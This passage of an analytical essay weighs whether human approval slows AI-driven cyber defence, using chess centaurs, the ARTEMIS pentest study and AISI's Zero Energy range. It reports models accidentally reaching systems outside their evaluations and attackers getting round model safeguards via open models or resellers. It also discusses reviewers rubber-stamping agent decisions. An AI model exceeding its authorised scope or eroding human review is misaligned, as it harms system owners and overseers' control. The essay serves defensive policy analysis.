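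Attack therefore resembles chess more closely than defence does. If the comparison holds at all, human help will probably stop improving attacking machines first, while human defenders still have useful knowledge of their own networks. Defenders might gain little from this, because it also means that attackers' machines may improve faster than theirs.

The differences in defence may also shrink. CyberArena's automatic checks already show an agent whether its patch has broken a service, and developers can train agents on many such simulated networks. A simulation won't show that the finance department can't tolerate an hour's outage on the last day of the quarter, but somebody could put that in the agent's instructions. Much of what people know and machines don't can be written down in advance like this, which supports involving people in preparation more strongly than requiring their approval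 during an attack.

Defenders have an advantage over centaurs because a language model can explain in words why it proposes disabling an account, while a chess engine gives its partner only a score and a line of moves. A reviewer can check the explanation against what they know, but reading it takes time, and a fluent explanation of a bad decision may persuade them to accept it.

A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, offers a more hopeful precedent than chess. When hacking tools such as Metasploit and sqlmap spread in the 2000s, people feared they would make attacks effortless, but both sides adopted them and human skill still mattered. This is useful evidence that defenders can catch up, but weaker evidence that human skill will keep mattering, because a person still had to decide where to point Metasploit and what to do next, and an autonomous agent now makes those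 decisions itself.

### ARTEMIS and the professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct test of AI agents against skilled people on a real network. Penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines.

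The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. It uses a supervising model that assigns tasks to other agents, up to eight at once in this trial, and a separate component that checks each finding before submission. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours. A finding scored more points if it was serious, hard to detect or hard to exploit, and participants lost part of the credit if they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it.

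| Entrant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its ranking doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the score, because it came second for severity and third for technical complexity. The best professional had studied the network from outside before the official start, which probably helped.

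Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for the ARTEMIS agent with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version, which used GPT-5, beat only five of the ten people. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional.

People and agents missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page in a browser. ARTEMIS, which had trouble with graphical pages, missed this, reported some minor faults in the same system and moved on. Six professionals exploited a server-management page, but none exploited an older server with the same flaw, because their browsers would not load its outdated page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into the older server from the command line.

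That pattern suggests that a professional working with ARTEMIS would have found more than either alone. The ten people found 49 different valid flaws between them, and most appeared in only one or two people's results, so each person left many for a partner to find. But Lin and colleagues didn't test a mixed team.

The researchers did test what hints could add. They took four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints ranging from detailed instructions to just the name of the machine. It found each flaw at least once. The agent could apparently carry out the attacks but had not recognised where to try them, and a skilled partner might help with that. However, the researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the hints, unlike a partner in a real test.

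This evidence counts against premise 2 for the models of 2025, which still made errors that a competent person could recognise. It is weak evidence about the models of December 2026, which are much stronger in general. Lin and colleagues also expected better computer-use agents to fix the trouble with graphical pages.

The study provides even less evidence about premise 4. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have stopped, so nobody was really defending the network.

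### Premise 3: will attackers do without approval?

This premise is very probably true, because it requires only that some attackers let machines act alone, and they have the means to do so. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, or if it meets another of the company's criteria. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch in November.

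The public version of such a model has safeguards, but attackers have other sources. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. The attackers combine software made for security testing with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. In the NCSC's view, the weaknesses being exploited are not new (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*).

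Attackers also have less reason than defenders to check each step. If an agent tries a bad exploit on somebody else's server, the attacker may lose only a few cents of computing. Machines have broken into real systems by accident. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside the tests, mostly by simple means such as exposed passwords.

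An attack that uses agents may still involve human approval, though. The professionals who attacked student networks in April supervised the agents they ran. An attacker who needs to stay hidden for months has a good reason to do the same. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in all the individual challenges on simulated network attacks but in only 52% of those on evasion, almost the same share as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Fully unattended attacks may therefore be most common where the attacker doesn't mind being noticed, as in quick thefts and extortion.

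### Premise 4: how approval time adds up

Whether human approval makes a defender too slow depends on how many actions need it. Suppose a company's agents must take 20 actions to remove an intruder, and each action depends on the one before. The agents need one minute for each action, and a person needs five minutes to approve one.

| Arrangement | Time to finish | Time if the reviewer first needs 30 minutes to reach a computer |
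|---|---|---|
| No approval | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Approval of the two most consequential actions | 30 minutes | Up to 60 minutes |
| Approval of all 20 actions | 120 minutes | 150 minutes |

If an attack takes an hour to do serious damage and the agents notice it after 20 minutes, they have 40 minutes to respond. They finish in time with no approval or selective approval, but 80 minutes late with full approval. All three arrangements would work against an attacker who needs five hours. None would work against one who needs 15 minutes, so the company would have to rely on defences already in place.

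Requiring a reviewer to approve every action works even less well when several incidents happen at once. If the agents propose 30 actions an hour and each takes five minutes to review, the reviewer can handle only 12, so the queue grows by 18 an hour. After two hours, a new proposal will wait three hours for review. If only one action in ten needs approval, the reviewer has 15 minutes of work an hour, and a proposal that arrives at a random time waits less than a minute on average before the review starts. An attacker could also overload the reviewer by setting off false alarms.

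The benefit of reviewing a decision varies far more than the time it takes. Suppose the agents are wrong in 2% of their decisions and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. If wrongly shutting down the company's login system costs $200,000, reviewing that decision saves $2,400 on average, before counting the cost of delay or of good decisions the reviewer rejects. If wrongly disconnecting one laptop costs $100, the review saves $1.20. A five-minute review may be worthwhile for the login system but almost certainly isn't for the laptop.

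The NCSC recommends judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, blocking one known malicious address needs little supervision, because it affects few people and a person can undo it within seconds. But an agent that may disconnect one laptop without approval could disconnect 500, so the rules would also need to limit the total.

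Premise 4 is therefore convincing when the defender approves every action, but much less so when the defender approves only a few. Selective approval is also risky, because somebody has to decide in advance which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and an attacker may find a harmful action that the rules treat as routine.

### The attacker chooses the moment

A chess clock gives both players the same amount of time, and each player's time runs only on their own turn. In the freestyle tournaments, a centaur had as long to check an engine's move as the opponent had to find one. A cyber attacker has no such clock and can prepare for months, start at 3 a.m. on a public holiday, stop when somebody notices and return the next week. In the example above, a 30-minute wait for the reviewer makes selective approval too slow for the one-hour attack.

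AI also shortens the attacker's preparation. The NCSC thinks that attackers with AI can already study a target and find its flaws in minutes instead of weeks, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

But defenders can also act before an attack, when decisions need not be fast. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, after the December test, the agency told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Once a service is off the internet, defenders don't need to make quick decisions about it during an attack from outside, so they can take a month to approve its removal without slowing any later response.

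Preparing in advance can be useful for protecting the computers that control factories and power plants, many of which can't be patched within three days, let alone hours. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* argues that the only timeline their owners control is how long these computers stay exposed to the internet. ZackS similarly gained time on the clock by preparing an opening before the game.

Patching leaves less time for human decisions, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs. Even so, a person's reading time may be the smallest part of the delay. If agents take an hour to test a patch and an engineer takes 15 minutes to approve it, the company can finish within hours. If the patch needs approval from a committee that meets once a week, it waits three and a half days on average. Such a company could remove most of the delay and still have a person approve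 each patch.

### The December test and its missing defenders

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the strongest evidence so far of what an unaided machine can do to a network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI network, which had weak defences and a route planted by its designers. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route.

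GPT-6.2 Astra broke in and completed the task in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The samples are small, but GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78%.

The newer model was also faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had expected the network to remain difficult for longer. It was struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks.

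That result supports premise 3, because it shows that an attacker could leave the whole job to a machine. It can't settle premise 4. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. Since nobody approved or rejected any defensive action, the test can't show how much requiring approval hampers defenders.

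A defending team with 15 hours might have noticed and removed the intruder, even if a person had to approve every step. But the model might also have hidden its activity or moved faster if it had faced opposition. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The time they took therefore leaves out some of the work of breaking in.

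Zero Energy also differs from a real company in other ways that make comparison hard. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do. That is reasonable for their hacking ability, but a model may succeed less often against a team that actively defends its network than against undefended machines.

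GPT-6 Astra had not succeeded against fully hardened targets in Irregular's September tests, but it solved Zero Energy every time. The two organisations used different targets, and the head start may have helped, so "hardened" evidently does not mean the same level of security in every test.

The rate of improvement is more worrying for human approval than any single measured time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of GPT-6 Astra's time. Another improvement of that size would bring the median below six hours, and one more would bring it to about two. A 120-minute response would then leave no margin, though a 30-minute response would still leave some. These figures are only illustrative, because a response team and a larger network could change all of them.

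### Can a weaker defender hold a draw?

A weaker chess player can sometimes survive by making the position simple or closed. Daniel Naroditsky and his outdated engine did this once against Stockfish in 2014. If security worked the same way, defenders who keep people involved in decisions might do well enough even if they were weaker than their attackers.

A draw in security could mean that the attacker gives up, or that they get in but do no lasting harm. If extortionists encrypt a company's files and the company restores them from backups the next day, both sides have spent some effort and the company pays no ransom. Theft is different, since nobody can take back stolen medical records. So whether a defender can draw depends on what the attacker wants, as well as on how strong the two sides are.

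Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, uses "Digital Security Equilibrium" to describe a state in which cyberspace has harm and conflict but not catastrophe. Computer Weekly reports that he thinks it can last if governments work at it for many years. But he doubts that two of the conditions behind it will survive AI. One is that advanced code that can do harm can normally do offsetting good as well. He worries most about powerful tools reaching people who did not have them before.

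The comparison with a drawn game fails in one respect, because a draw ends the game but an attacker who fails can try again. If a defender stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of stopping 100 in a row is 37%. At the median cost per attempt in the December test, 100 attempts would cost $16,800.

Several layers of defence greatly improve the odds. If the same defender also contains 90% of break-ins before they cause serious damage, the chance of at least one serious incident in 100 attempts falls from 63% to about 10%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. On Zero Energy, each model either succeeded in every completed run or failed in every run, so a defender may be safe from one model for months and then lose to the next at its first attempt.

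Attackers also choose between targets. A criminal who will take money from anyone is likely to leave a well-defended company for an easier target, so the well-defended company can do well without being stronger than the attacker's machine. A spy who wants a particular laboratory's research won't switch to another target.

Defenders are still holding on overall. In early November, NCSC head Richard Horne warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, but officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software companies were finding. AI was also helping to fix flaws, and the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the agency reported the marked rise in attacks that use AI. The two reports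 are compatible, since AI-assisted attacks can become more common before the total number of attacks rises, but they suggest that defenders are finding it harder to hold on.

### Skill and authority

People who apply the lesson of chess to cyber defence often argue that humans no longer add skill, so their approval doesn't improve decisions, and that humans should therefore no longer have authority over what the machines do. The first claim is empirical and an experiment could test it, but the second wouldn't follow even if the first were true.

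Chismon argues for human involvement partly on grounds of authority. He thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, because success is hard to measure and a mistake can be so damaging. He notes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same, except that they can't reprimand an attacker. A board could reasonably want someone to hold responsible even if that person's decisions were slightly worse than the machine's.

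Some decisions also depend on what an organisation values. Suppose a hospital's agents discover an intruder copying patient records, and the only sure way to stop the theft is to disconnect systems that doctors are using. The agents may predict the consequences better than any manager. The hospital still has to decide how much risk to patients it will accept to protect their privacy, and being better at hacking doesn't entitle a machine to make that choice.

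A person can also have useful skill but be too slow to make each decision. An expert might judge suspicious addresses slightly better than an agent, but should still not approve each block, because the attack would be over before they finished.

People can be responsible for an action they did not weigh beforehand, though Chismon seems to assume otherwise. A manager answers for decisions that staff make under agreed rules. In the same way, a security chief could set limits on what agents may do, require approval for a few actions, inspect the rest afterwards and keep the power to stop the system. People would keep authority without delaying most responses. The hospital could consult its doctors in advance, when there is time, and decide which systems its agents may disconnect.

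The NCSC's proposed Cyber Shield for Britain would use agents to find and repair flaws "beyond human scale", but under the control of individual organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention. Chismon cautions that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough, and he advises starting with low-risk work such as summarising intelligence for analysts.

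If requiring human approval makes the results worse, an organisation should know how much worse. The requirement may also give people little real authority. A reviewer who receives 30 proposals an hour has two minutes for each and may start to approve nearly all of them, as the players in the campus contest did with their assistant's commands. The organisation would then have slower responses and a named approver on record, but the machine would in practice be making the decisions.
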